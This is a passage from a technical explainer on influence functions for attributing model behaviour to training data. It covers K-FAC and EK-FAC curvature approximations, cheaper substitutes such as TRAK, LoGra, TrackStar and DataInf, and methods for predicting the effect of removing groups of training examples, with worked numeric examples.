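A layer with weight matrix $W$ turns its input activations $a$ into outputs $s=Wa$. Let $b$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $s$. Raising the weight $W_{jk}$ slightly raises $s_j$ by $a_k$ times as much, so the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight is $b_ja_k$. The gradient for the whole layer is therefore the matrix $ba^\top$. For example, inputs of $(1,2)$ and output gradients of $(3,-1)$ give

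$$ba^\top=\begin{pmatrix}3&6\\-1&-2\end{pmatrix}.$$

In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the gradient for one example has a million entries, but 2,000 numbers determine all of them.

The same gradients also give the curvature. For networks that output probabilities and train on cross-entropy, as language models do, $G$ is the average of $gg^\top$ over the data, where $g$ is the gradient written as one long vector. The labels for these gradients have to be sampled from the model's predicted probabilities, not taken from the training data. Suppose a two-class classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.99. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit has size 0.01 if the sampled label is the correct class and 0.99 if it is the other class. Its average square is $0.99\times0.01^2+0.01\times0.99^2=0.0099$, which is the true curvature. Always using the correct label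 would give 0.0001, 99 times too small.

### K-FAC's two assumptions

For the layer with a million weights, $G$ contains a block of $10^{12}$ entries, one for every pair of weights, which take up 4 terabytes at four bytes each. The entry that pairs $W_{jk}$ with $W_{lm}$ is the average of $b_jb_la_ka_m$. K-FAC makes two assumptions:

- Gradients in different layers are uncorrelated. $G$ then has one block per layer and zeros elsewhere, so we can invert each block separately.
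- A layer's inputs are independent of its output gradients. The average of the product then splits into a product of averages, $\mathbb{E}[b_jb_l]\,\mathbb{E}[a_ka_m]$.

Two matrices with a million entries each now replace the block: $M_a=\mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$ for the inputs and $M_b=\mathbb{E}[bb^\top]$ for the output gradients. If $V$ is the query's gradient for this layer, arranged in the same shape as $W$, multiplying it by the inverse of the block amounts to computing

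$$M_b^{-1}\,V\,M_a^{-1}.$$

For a layer with $d$ inputs and $d$ outputs, this reduces the number of operations needed for inversion from $O(d^6)$ to $O(d^3)$, according to *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026). With $d=1{,}000$, that is roughly $10^9$ operations instead of $10^{18}$.

Neither assumption holds exactly in a real network. The earlier model whose output is the product of two weights, both 0.5, is a network with two layers of one weight each. Its gradients all lie along the direction in which both weights rise together. The true curvature in that direction is 0.5, but treating the layers as uncorrelated gives 0.25, which doubles every influence score if the damping is small. The ranking of examples stays the same because the error is the same for every example, but in a larger network the error differs from one direction to another.

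K-FAC assumes that inputs $a$ and gradients $b$ are independent. Suppose that, for a single weight, $a^2$ is 4 for half of the examples and 0 for the rest, and the same is true of $b^2$. K-FAC multiplies the two averages and estimates the curvature as $2\times2=4$. The true curvature is the average of $a^2b^2$, which is 8 if large inputs always coincide with large gradients and 0 if they never do.

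### EK-FAC's corrected eigenvalues

K-FAC implies a full set of eigenvectors for the block, one for every pair of an eigenvector of $M_a$ and an eigenvector of $M_b$. It takes the curvature along each of these directions to be the product of the two eigenvalues. EK-FAC keeps the directions but measures the curvature along them:

1. Run the model on training data, sample labels from its predictions, and average $aa^\top$ and $bb^\top$ to obtain $M_a$ and $M_b$.
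2. Compute the eigenvectors of the two matrices, $Q_a$ and $Q_b$.
3. Go through data again. Rotate each sampled gradient into the new directions with $Q_b^\top(ba^\top)Q_a$, square its entries, and average them over the data. In the example layer, this gives a million corrected eigenvalues.
4. For each query, rotate its gradient in the same way, divide every entry by the corresponding eigenvalue plus the damping $\lambda$, and rotate the result back.

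The three tables for this layer hold 3 million numbers, or 12 megabytes. The first three steps run once per model, and the fourth needs only matrix multiplications.

In the example with a single weight, EK-FAC gives the correct curvature of 8 or 0 because it averages the square of $ab$. In larger layers it can still be wrong, since its directions come from K-FAC and may not be the true eigenvectors. Suppose a block has curvature 1 along each of two EK-FAC directions and an interaction of 0.9 between them. EK-FAC ignores the interaction and uses a curvature of 1 in every direction between them, while the true curvature is 1.9 along one diagonal and 0.1 along the other. The exact inverse gives the second diagonal a weight of 10, compared with 1 under EK-FAC.

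*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) cites a proof that EK-FAC approximates $G$ at least as accurately as K-FAC in the Frobenius norm, which adds up the squared errors of all the matrix entries. The guarantee doesn't extend to the inverse of $G$, which the influence formula uses, because small errors in $G$ along flat directions can greatly change the inverse while barely affecting the norm.

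*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026), which traces the outputs of vision-language models, reports that EK-FAC had a cosine similarity of 0.997 to 0.9996 with the target in small settings where the exact curvature matrix could be built. This agreement is very close, but it is weak evidence about large networks. Heavy damping would also produce a high cosine for almost any approximation, because it makes every damped inverse resemble a multiple of the identity.

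Grosse and colleagues set the damping in each layer to a tenth of that layer's mean eigenvalue. A few steep directions can dominate this mean. If one eigenvalue is 1,000 and 999 others are 0.01, the mean is about 1.01 and the damping is about 0.1, ten times the smaller eigenvalues. The damped inverse then gives the 999 flat directions a weight of about 9 instead of 100. So even a damping rule that adapts to each layer may remove most of the differences between that layer's flat directions.

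### Fitting EK-FAC to a transformer

K-FAC assumes that each example contributes one product $ba^\top$ to a layer's gradient. A transformer applies the same weights to every token, so a sequence's gradient is a sum of such products, one per token. The curvature then depends on how these terms are related. For $T$ tokens, it is $T$ times that of one token if the terms are independent and average to zero, and $T^2$ times if they are identical. For the 512-token sequences that Grosse and colleagues used, the two cases differ by a factor of 512.

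No single correction works for the whole layer, because the correlation between tokens probably varies by direction. Grosse and colleagues suggest that directions related to grammatical roles may be nearly independent across tokens, while directions related to a text's topic may be correlated over long stretches. They fit $M_a$ and $M_b$ as if tokens were independent, then compute the eigenvalues from the gradient of the whole sequence. This gives the right curvature along each EK-FAC direction on average, but leaves out interactions between directions.

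They applied the method only to the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately, and held the attention layers, embeddings and other parameters fixed. They chose the MLP layers because these contain most of a transformer's parameters and because earlier research had located factual knowledge there. They acknowledge that this probably misses influence through the other parameters. A training sequence that mainly teaches a model where to direct its attention could get a low score for this reason alone.

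EK-FAC also takes a lot of memory. For a layer with $M$ inputs and $P$ outputs, it stores $M/P+P/M+1$ numbers per weight. A square layer therefore needs three times as much memory as its weights, and a layer with four times as many outputs as inputs needs 5.25 times as much. For their largest models, Grosse and colleagues split the curvature within each layer into smaller blocks and discarded the interactions between them.

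Treating the layers as uncorrelated makes the score a sum of separate contributions from each layer, so a user can see which parts of the network a training sequence affects. The gradient is also a sum over tokens, so the user can divide the score among the tokens of the sequence. But a token's share is not the effect of deleting it, because the gradient at one token also depends on the tokens before and after it.

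Software has since made the method easier to use. *Bergson* (2026) describes an open-source library that completed EK-FAC attribution on models with up to 14 billion parameters, using one machine with eight A100 processors. An older library, Kronfluence, worked on models up to the same size. Recent mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their weights, and neither library covers their expert layers if the software stores all the experts in one combined block.

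### Searching the training data

With EK-FAC, solving for a query takes little compute, and most of the remaining compute goes to the gradients of the training sequences. Computing these gradients for a whole pretraining corpus takes about as much compute as pretraining, whose cost Grosse and colleagues put at millions of dollars for the models of 2023. A naive search would repeat this computation for every query.

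Examining fewer sequences is one way to reduce the computation. Grosse and colleagues computed influence scores only for the 10,000 sequences with the highest TF-IDF scores. TF-IDF, a standard method in text search, scores a document by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. In the version they used, a shared token that occurs in one document in a thousand adds 6.9 to the score, while one that occurs in half of all documents adds 0.7. This filter biases the results because it excludes sequences that express the same idea in different words. Two queries may also produce different lists of influential sequences only because the filter selected different candidates.

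The alternative is query batching, which computes each training gradient once and compares it with many queries before discarding it. The queries' gradients must stay in memory, and for a large model each one takes as much space as the MLP weights. Storing them on disk doesn't help, because loading a gradient from disk takes longer than recomputing it.

Compression solves this problem. The gradient of a query with 30 tokens is the sum of 30 products $ba^\top$ in each layer, so 60,000 numbers describe it completely in the example layer. Step 4 of EK-FAC divides every entry by a different eigenvalue, so the result no longer has this simple form. But Grosse and colleagues found that a sum of 32 products still approximates it with negligible error in the scores. That takes 64,000 numbers per query instead of a million, so they could keep hundreds of queries in memory. For most of their experiments,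 they scanned at least 10 million unfiltered sequences, or about 5 billion tokens. This was only part of the pretraining data, so they probably missed sequences with higher scores.

### Validation against the PBRF

Retraining a large language model to check its influence scores would have taken too much compute, so Grosse and colleagues compared EK-FAC with the PBRF, the response of a model held near its current predictions and parameters. They ran small tests with two-hidden-layer perceptrons on regression data, MNIST and FashionMNIST, and with a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. For each of ten test examples, they scored 500 random training examples and computed the Pearson correlation between those scores and the PBRF. They compared EK-FAC with LiSSA and with the plain dot product of gradients.

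EK-FAC's correlations were similar to LiSSA's on every task, and both methods did better than the dot product. EK-FAC was orders of magnitude faster over the ten queries, even counting the time to fit it. That advantage grows with the number of queries, because LiSSA starts again for each one.

The comparison gave the same result for the 810-million-parameter language model when averaged over five queries on subjects such as inflation and the Canadian prime minister. The training sequences that EK-FAC ranked highest shared words with the query, while those that the dot product ranked highest had no noticeable relationship to it.

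Choosing training examples at random avoids the inflated correlations that come from testing on the most influential ones. But agreement with the PBRF is evidence about the curvature approximation, not about the effects of retraining. The validation also didn't cover the 52-billion-parameter model. Even for the 810-million-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues had to approximate the PBRF with many training steps and could not be sure they had reached its optimum.

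The tie with LiSSA is a little surprising, because LiSSA makes none of EK-FAC's independence assumptions and should be more accurate if it runs for long enough. Either EK-FAC's errors barely affected the correlations, or LiSSA stopped too early to become more accurate. Later tests of more accurate solvers, discussed below, make early stopping a plausible explanation.

### Cheaper substitutes

Several methods use less memory or computation than EK-FAC because they simplify the curvature further or shorten the gradients.

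Gradient similarity replaces $G$ with the identity matrix, which discards all information about curvature. The score is the dot product of the two gradients, or their cosine if the user also rescales them to length 1. In the earlier two-direction example, with curvatures of 0.5 and 0.01, both directions get the same weight instead of weights of 2 and 100. A gradient that is large because nearly every text produces it can then outweigh a smaller one that is specific to the query.

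TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced along with the linear datamodeling score, multiplies every gradient by a random matrix. This shortens it from $p$ entries to a few thousand, and the curvature matrix becomes small enough to invert exactly. Near the trained parameters, TRAK treats the network as a logistic regression whose features are these shortened gradients. Write $\phi_z$ for the shortened gradient of the model's output on example $z$, $\Phi$ for the matrix that stacks them for the whole training set, and $p_z$ for the probability the model gives to the correct label of $z$. For a single trained model, the score is

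$$\phi_q^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_z\,(1-p_z).$$

Random projection approximately preserves dot products, with an error in the cosine of about $1/\sqrt{k}$ for $k$ dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions the error is about 0.016, which could hide many real relationships if most gradients are almost orthogonal, as *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* found in its vision-language setting. Projection also blends directions before the inversion. If a projection combines the directions with curvatures of 0.5 and 0.01 equally into one, the average curvature is 0.255, and both get a weight of 1/0.255, or about 3.9. TRAK's small matrix does include interactions between layers, which EK-FAC discards.

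An ordinary random projection needs a matrix with 4 billion entries to shorten a million-entry gradient to 4,096 numbers. LoGra, introduced by Choe and colleagues in 2024, avoids this by using the product form of the gradient. It projects the layer's inputs and its output gradients separately, for example from 1,000 numbers to 64 each, and then multiplies the results. This also gives $64\times64=4{,}096$ numbers, but the two projection matrices have only 128,000 entries in total, and LoGra never has to form the full gradient. The shortened gradients for the whole training set fit on disk, so they don't have to be recomputed for each new query. The projections can be random, or they can keep the directions in which the inputs and output gradients vary most. With the second choice, LoGra tends to keep steep directions and drop flat ones, and Wang and colleagues list it among the methods that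 may discard low-curvature information.

TrackStar, which Chang and colleagues published in 2025, also uses compressed gradients. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, it estimates curvature separately for each block of parameters from the autocorrelation of these gradients, the average of $gg^\top$. The average includes gradients from both the training data and the queries, so a direction that many queries share, such as one produced by a common question template, counts for less. Because the gradients come from actual text rather than sampled labels, the matrix differs from $G$ as it did in the example of the classifier with a probability of 0.99.

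TrackStar then rescales the transformed gradients to length 1, so the score is a cosine. This keeps a few sequences with very large gradients from topping every list, but the score no longer estimates how much an example changes the query's loss. The rescaling also favours very short texts. Sindlinger and colleagues, who normalized all the methods they tested, found that for one of their models, 22% of the top sentences for factual queries were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute this to normalization, which raises the weight of a single name in a short sequence.

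DataInf, a 2023 method for models fine-tuned with small low-rank adapters, replaces the inverse of an average with an average of inverses. For a layer with training gradients $g_i$, it uses

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left(g_ig_i^\top+\lambda I\right)^{-1}=\frac1\lambda\left(I-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{g_ig_i^\top}{\lambda+\lVert g_i\rVert^2}\right).$$

The right-hand side requires only dot products, with no matrix inversion, so it is very fast to compute. But averaging inverses generally gives a different result from inverting an average. Suppose that the squared gradient along some direction is 2 for half of the examples and 0 for the others, and the damping is 0.1. The mean squared gradient is 1, so the exact weight is $1/1.1 \approx 0.91$, while DataInf's is the average of $1/2.1$ and $1/0.1$, or about 5.2.

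The formula also limits how much curvature can change the scores. Each term in the sum on the right has a trace of at most 1, so their average does too. Even across a million directions, the fractional reductions in weight therefore add up to at most 1. For example, one direction could lose all its weight, or ten could lose a tenth each. Unless the training gradients have a few directions strongly in common, DataInf is close to plain gradient similarity.

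### Separating the layers of approximation

More accurate curvature may not improve predictions of retraining, because the influence formula also rests on assumptions that networks violate, and an error in the curvature could be too small to matter or could cancel another error. Hong and colleagues tested this on their small digit classifiers, where they could compute the exact Hessian. They moved from the Hessian to K-FAC in four steps. They first replaced the Hessian with $G$, then removed interactions between layers, then replaced the exact blocks with EK-FAC, and finally replaced EK-FAC's eigenvalues with K-FAC's. To measure the curvature error, they multiplied training gradients by each approximate inverse and then by the true Hessian, and checked how far each result was from the original gradient.

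Approximations with lower error generally predicted the results of retraining on random subsets better, as measured by the linear datamodeling score (LDS). The exact Hessian scored highest or tied with $G$, followed by the exact blocks, EK-FAC and K-FAC. The differences shrank as training approached convergence. Deeper networks had lower scores with every method, while width had a smaller effect.

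The table shows how much each step from the exact Hessian to K-FAC contributed to the total drop in LDS. The last column gives the share of the curvature error that came from the final step. The first three rows are for networks of depth 8 and width 16, and the others are for networks trained for 100 epochs.

| Network | Hessian to $G$ | Removing interactions between layers | Exact blocks to EK-FAC | EK-FAC to K-FAC | Curvature error, EK-FAC to K-FAC |
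|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 epochs | 72% | 13% | −2% | 18% | 60% |
| 100 epochs | 19% | 26% | 30% | 24% | 58% |
| 1,000 epochs | 5% | 47% | 9% | 39% | 41% |
| Depth 1, width 16 | 12% | 9% | 34% | 46% | 65% |
| Depth 4, width 16 | 40% | 25% | 12% | 24% | 52% |
| Depth 1, width 32 | 12% | 47% | 10% | 31% | 70% |
| Depth 1, width 64 | 19% | 25% | 21% | 35% | 35% |
| Depth 1, width 128 | 14% | 43% | 10% | 32% | 45% |

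Hong and colleagues conclude that K-FAC's inaccurate eigenvalues account for most of the curvature error and most of the drop in LDS. Their figures support this for the error in five of the eight settings, but not for LDS, where the step from EK-FAC to K-FAC accounts for at most 46% of the drop. In three settings, removing interactions between layers had the largest effect. EK-FAC also omits these interactions, and correcting the eigenvalues doesn't restore them.

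Replacing the Hessian with $G$ in the digit classifier introduced a large error after 10 epochs and a small one after 1,000. The part of the Hessian that $G$ leaves out shrinks as the network fits its training data. Language models don't usually fit their training data closely, so the result at 1,000 epochs may not apply to them.

These percentages are shares of a total loss, so even a large share may not matter if the loss is small. Hong and colleagues, however, describe the 72% as a drop of 71.6 percentage points in LDS. The experiments also used a curvature cut-off instead of damping. With the damping common in practice, the methods would probably give more similar scores.

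### Correcting EK-FAC with more computation

Wang and colleagues tested the value of a better inverse on larger networks. Their solver, ASTRA, uses EK-FAC to speed up LiSSA's recursion. If $v$ is the query's gradient and $\hat G$ is the EK-FAC approximation, each step is

$$t_{k+1}=t_k-\alpha(\hat G+\lambda I)^{-1}\left[(G+\lambda I)t_k-v\right].$$

The bracket measures how far the current answer is from satisfying the exact equation. Starting from zero with $\alpha=1$, the first step gives the EK-FAC answer, and later steps correct it. Suppose the true curvature in some direction, including damping, is 0.5 and EK-FAC estimates it as 0.8. For a gradient of 1, the correct answer is 2. EK-FAC gives 1.25, and the next two steps give 1.72 and 1.89. If EK-FAC's estimate were less than half the true curvature, steps with $\alpha=1$ would overshoot by more each time, so a smaller $\alpha$ is safer.

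Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on perceptrons for regression and image classification, a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, and a GPT-2 language model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. They used the same damping for both methods, so any difference came from how each computed the inverse. For each task they retrained on 100 random halves of the data, with several random seeds, and averaged the LDS over 100 queries. The GPT-2 test alone took 1,000 fine-tuning runs.

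ASTRA improved the LDS in almost all settings, to about 0.5 in many of them and often to 0.6 when Wang and colleagues averaged the scores of several trained models. The improvement was largest for the ResNet-9, where averaged ASTRA scores gave an LDS of 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. If the 0.25 is for a single model, some of the gain came from averaging. But EK-FAC is also particularly weak in convolutional networks like the ResNet-9, because it assumes that gradients at different positions in an image are uncorrelated and have the same statistics everywhere.

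These results are stronger evidence than a comparison between unrelated methods, since ASTRA and EK-FAC approximate the same number. They also suggest that some of influence functions' poor reputation comes from inaccurate solvers. Wang and colleagues note that LiSSA has done worse than a plain dot product in some published comparisons, even though in principle it is more accurate than EK-FAC. Stopping LiSSA early or choosing a poor learning rate could explain this.

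Even with a better inverse, much of the outcome remains unexplained, since an LDS of 0.5 or 0.6 is far from a perfect ranking. ASTRA also needs a few hundred extra steps per query. Its largest test was on GPT-2, so how much it would improve scores for models with billions of parameters is unknown.

### Cases where better curvature did not help

In some comparisons, the method with the cruder curvature approximation scores higher. When Tan and colleagues tested ResNet-18, TRAK had a much higher LDS than EK-FAC, even though TRAK randomly projects its gradients to a lower dimension. The network was convolutional, which probably hurt EK-FAC. The two methods also differ in more than their treatment of curvature, so the result doesn't show that a cruder approximation is better.

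The evidence from pretrained language models is also mixed. Sindlinger and colleagues used the removal test described earlier to compare gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC on GPT-2-style models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. The property they tested was a grammatical construction or a fact. Each method ranked at least 5 million training sentences, and the researchers counted how many of the top ten had the property.

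K-FAC did best on all four grammatical constructions, and 30% to 86% of its top ten sentences contained the construction. TrackStar did best on facts, where the highest precision was 35% for one training corpus and 26% for the other. Gradient similarity was consistently the weakest, which supports using some estimate of curvature. But correcting K-FAC's eigenvalues didn't clearly improve the results, so Sindlinger and colleagues used plain K-FAC throughout.

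This doesn't directly contradict the results on digit classifiers, where the correction raised the LDS. Sindlinger and colleagues applied K-FAC to compressed, normalized gradients, and compression may remove the detail that the corrected eigenvalues describe. They also trained one model per setting and used a different measure, which counts a sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" as a miss for a query about "himself", even if the sentence helped the model learn the construction.

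Sindlinger and colleagues also cite two comparisons on fine-tuned models. In one, K-FAC and EK-FAC agreed with leave-one-out retraining more closely than TrackStar did. In the other, gradient similarity often matched EK-FAC.

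## Predicting the removal of many examples

People often want to know what a group of training examples, such as everything one annotator wrote, contributed to a model. Influence functions predict the effect of removing a group by adding up the predictions for its members. Once a user has scored every example, predicting the effect of removing any group therefore takes only a sum, and the 100 examples with the largest scores form the group of 100 with the largest predicted effect.

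The sum of individual influences becomes less accurate as groups grow. The numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 have a mean of 4. If we remove 3 and 10, the influence formula predicts a change of +0.25 for the 3 and −1.5 for the 10, or −1.25 in total. Retraining on 1 and 2 gives a mean of 1.5, a change of −2.5.

Part of the error also occurs in single removals, because a derivative at zero ignores the curvature lost with each example. The rest comes from interactions between the removed examples, so adding up the exact effects of single removals would also give the wrong answer. Removing only the 3 raises the mean by 0.33 and removing only the 10 lowers it by 2, which adds up to −1.67. Removing both changes the mean by −2.5, because the 10 has more weight once the 3 is gone, and removing it then lowers the mean by 2.83.

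Interactions are strongest among near-duplicates. Suppose that ten identical examples are the only ones that depend on a parameter $\theta$. Each has the loss $(\theta-1)^2/2$, and a penalty adds $\theta^2/2$ to the total. Training gives $\theta=0.909$. Removing one copy lowers $\theta$ only to 0.900, because the other nine have the same loss. Removing all ten lowers it to 0, but the influence formula predicts a fall of only 0.083, one-eleventh of the actual fall.

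### The Newton step

A Newton step corrects for the lost curvature. For a group $S$, it predicts the parameter change

$$\frac1n\Big(H-\frac1n\sum_{i\in S}H_i\Big)^{-1}\sum_{i\in S}\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta),$$

where $H_i$ is the Hessian of the loss on example $i$. The influence formula is the same except that it inverts the full $H$. In the example of the mean, the two removed points account for half of the curvature, so the Newton step predicts $-1.25/0.5=-2.5$. This is exact because the loss is quadratic, and it is also exact for the ten copies.

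The Newton step needs a new inverse Hessian for every group of removed examples, and its prediction for a group isn't the sum of its predictions for the individual examples. A user therefore can't find the most influential group by ranking single examples. For these reasons, Newton steps are rarely used for large models.

### Accurate rankings with inaccurate sizes

In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested the summed scores on five datasets, using logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. They wanted to make the approximation as inaccurate as possible, so most groups consisted of similar examples or of examples with large scores for the same query. They then retrained the model without each group in turn.

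The summed scores ranked the groups well, with Spearman correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but they were often far from the actual size of the effect. They usually underestimated it, except when removing a group lowered the loss on the query. The largest groups were a hundred times the size of the smallest, and larger groups tend to have larger effects, so the correlations might be lower among groups of equal size.

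The Newton step was much more accurate than the summed scores on most of the datasets where Koh and colleagues computed it. Most of the error in the summed scores therefore came from ignoring the curvature lost by removing the examples, rather than from the logistic loss not being quadratic.

The summed scores also predicted the effect of removing groups that arose naturally. On a dataset of sentence pairs, Koh and colleagues predicted the effect of removing everything a given crowdworker had written. The Spearman correlation between the predicted effects and those measured by retraining was 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genre of the text. The number of examples a crowdworker had written did not predict that crowdworker's influence.

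### When the ranking fails

Koh and colleagues show that accurate rankings are not guaranteed. If a group consists of $m$ copies of one example with leverage $h$, the Newton step's prediction for a query is the summed score multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{1-mh}.$$

Leverage measures how much an example determines the model's prediction on that example. Each of the ten copies above has a leverage of 1/11, so the factor is 11. The factor is always at least 1, which explains the underestimates in this case. It is at most $1+\sigma_{\max}/\lambda$, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the total Hessian without the penalty and $\lambda$ is the penalty's strength. Stronger regularization therefore brings predicted and actual effects closer together.

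As with single examples, groups with different factors can be ranked in the wrong order. If a group contains examples with both positive and negative effects, the predicted sign can also be wrong. Suppose two examples have predicted effects of +2 and −1 on a query and don't interact, and their leverages are 0.1 and 0.9. The predicted total is +1, but under a quadratic loss the actual effects are about +2.2 and −10, for a total of about −7.8.

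With penalties as weak as those in the experiments, the theory allows much lower correlations than Koh and colleagues observed. They left open why the correlations were so high on real datasets, and whether they would also be high for neural networks.

### Second-order corrections

The Newton step is equivalent to an infinite series when the loss is quadratic. Let $R=\frac1nH^{-1}\sum_{i\in S}H_i$, which measures the share of the curvature that the group accounts for. The Newton step multiplies the influence formula's parameter change by

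$$I+R+R^2+R^3+\dots$$

The influence formula keeps only the first term. In the example of the mean, $R$ is 1/2, so one term gives −1.25, two give −1.875, and the total approaches −2.5. The second term multiplies the curvature of each group member by the parameter change due to each of the other members, so it includes interactions between pairs.

Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, use a second-order expansion to approximate how removing a group of examples changes the parameters. On linear models, their estimates correlated better with the results of retraining than the usual sums of individual influences did, especially when the removal changed the model a lot. They also used the second-order estimates to choose more influential groups.

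A second-order estimate is still an approximation near zero, and it can fail when a group accounts for most of the curvature in some direction. For the ten copies, $R$ is 10/11, so the first two terms of the series give a predicted fall of 0.158, while the true fall is 0.909. The correction is also not additive, because it depends on which examples are removed together.

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* instead keeps the usual estimate of the parameter change but expands the query's loss to second order. Suppose the query is the value 2, whose loss is 2 at the original fit. After removing 3 and 10, the usual formula predicts a loss of −0.5, which is impossible. Including the curvature of the query's loss gives 0.28, compared with 0.125 after retraining. The prediction improves even though the predicted change in the fit is still only half the true change.

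Using many more terms is possible but takes much more computation. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes a method by Gunn that estimates higher-order terms from random combinations of them. The method can predict the effect of removing any group of examples if the terms shrink quickly enough. The number of training runs grows roughly with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as many runs.

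### Rescaled influence functions

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, recover part of the Newton step's accuracy without losing additivity. They compute a separate Newton step for removing each example alone, then add up these steps for the group. In logistic regression and similar models, this simply divides each example's influence by $1-h_i$, where $h_i$ is its leverage. For logistic regression,

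$$h_i=\frac1n\,p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i^\top H^{-1}x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the example's input and $p_i$ is the predicted probability of one of the two classes. Computing the leverage takes one product with an inverse Hessian that the user already needs. In the experiments, the extra running time was negligible.

Each of the four numbers has leverage 1/4, so the rescaled prediction for removing 3 and 10 is $-1.25/0.75=-1.67$. Rescaling corrects the error in each single removal but omits the interaction between removals. For the ten copies, it predicts a fall of 0.091, which is hardly better than the 0.083 predicted without rescaling.

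Leverage also explains why the plain formula is less accurate when a model has many parameters per example. Without regularization, the leverages in logistic regression add up to the number of parameters $d$, so their average over $n$ examples is $d/n$. With 512 parameters and 40,000 movie reviews, the average is 0.013, and the correction is usually around 1%. With 2,048 parameters and 9,600 pictures of cats and dogs, the average is 0.21, and the plain formula underestimates a typical example's effect by about a fifth. Regularization lowers these figures.

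Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the method with logistic regression on five datasets of images, sounds and emails, removing 0.1% to 5% of the training examples. The image and sound features came from networks that they kept fixed. The rescaled predictions were close to the retraining results in almost every case, while the plain predictions were usually too small. On the cat and dog images, the plain formula also ranked groups in the wrong order, because its error depended on how the groups had been chosen.

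Two further tests support leverage as the explanation. As Rubinstein and Hopkins reduced the number of movie reviews, the plain formula lost accuracy sooner than the rescaled one. On images of dogs and fish, where the model had more parameters than examples, the plain formula worked only with strong regularization.

These results also suggest an answer to the question Koh and colleagues left open. If most examples have similar leverage, the plain formula underestimates their effects by similar proportions, so their ranking stays nearly the same.

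The theoretical guarantee for rescaling is narrower than the experiments might suggest. It applies to convex losses and bounds the rescaled estimate's distance from the Newton step, not from the result of retraining. It also requires different examples to affect mostly different directions, a condition that near-duplicates violate. Rescaling therefore helps least when all the copies of a repeated document are removed.

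### How fast the errors grow

In a later paper, *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) work out how the errors depend on the numbers of examples $n$, parameters $d$ and removed examples $k$. They study logistic regression on normally distributed inputs. The table gives the typical size of the parameter differences, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

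| Difference | Random group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Newton step and retraining | $kd/n^2$ | $(k^2+kd)/n^2$ |
| Influence formula and Newton step | $(k^{3/2}d^{1/2}+k^{1/2}d^{3/2})/n^2$ | $(k^2+k^{1/2}d^{3/2})/n^2$ |

When $d$ is much larger than $k$, the influence formula's error exceeds the Newton step's by a factor of about $\sqrt{d/k}$. Removing 4 examples from a model with 400 parameters gives a factor of about 10. When $k$ is much larger than $d$, the Newton step is still more accurate for random groups, but the worst-case rates no longer show an advantage.

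The rates are easier to interpret as a share of the effect. Removing a random group changes the parameters by roughly $\sqrt{kd}/n$ in this setting, so the influence formula's relative error is about

$$\frac{k+d}{n}.$$

The $k/n$ part is the fraction of the data removed, and the $d/n$ part is the average leverage. A model with many parameters per example can therefore have a large error even if only one example is removed.

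Rubinstein and Hopkins also propose multiplying the rescaled prediction by $n/(n-k)$, which corrects for the curvature lost when a random group is removed. The corrected prediction is about as accurate as the Newton step for large random groups. The factor is the same for every group of a given size, so it doesn't change their ranking. The corrected prediction can overshoot in tiny datasets. For the four numbers, it is −3.33 instead of −2.5.

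The proof assumes that $k$ and $d$ are both far below $\sqrt n$. With a million examples, both must be far below 1,000, where the relative error is tiny anyway. Rubinstein and Hopkins expect similar rates for larger random removals, and their experiments fit this. In one test with 65,536 examples and 512 parameters, which the proof does not cover, the Newton step and the doubly rescaled formula were substantially more accurate than the other two methods.

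Their more general theorem also improves on earlier guarantees by requiring the loss to curve upward strongly only near the point where the Newton step ends, rather than everywhere. But for a non-convex loss, it shows only that the step ends near some local minimum, and retraining a neural network might lead to a different one.

### Groups in neural networks

The experiments described so far in this section used linear models with convex losses, including logistic regression. *Groups Don't Move as One* also tests a multilayer perceptron on MNIST and a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. These tests use the PBRF as the reference, so they measure linearization error, not agreement with retraining.

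For each model and removal size, the researchers drew 100 random groups and optimized the PBRF for each. They compared the predicted and actual changes in loss on 100 queries using the Spearman correlation and $R^2$. $R^2$ is one minus the squared prediction error divided by the variation in the actual changes, and the predictions are not rescaled. If the actual changes average zero and every prediction is half the actual change, the Spearman correlation is 1 but $R^2$ is 0.75.

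The table gives medians over the queries. The last two columns are for corrections described below.

| Model and share removed | Spearman, plain sum | $R^2$, plain sum | $R^2$, one factor | $R^2$, two clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 10% | 0.988 | 0.901 | 0.946 | 0.985 |
| Logistic regression, 30% | 0.984 | 0.862 | 0.891 | 0.945 |
| Perceptron, 1% | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.998 | 1.00 |
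| Perceptron, 10% | 0.997 | 0.978 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Perceptron, 30% | 0.992 | 0.921 | 0.964 | 0.968 |
| ResNet-9, 1% | 0.986 | 0.891 | 0.965 | 0.975 |

As in the study by Koh and colleagues, the plain sums rank groups better than they predict the sizes of the effects. The ResNet-9 loses as much accuracy when 1% of its data is removed as the logistic regression does when 10% or more is removed. Multiplying each group's predicted parameter change by a single factor, chosen to account for the lost curvature, removes about two thirds of the ResNet's squared error. Most of that error was therefore in the overall size of the change rather than in its direction.

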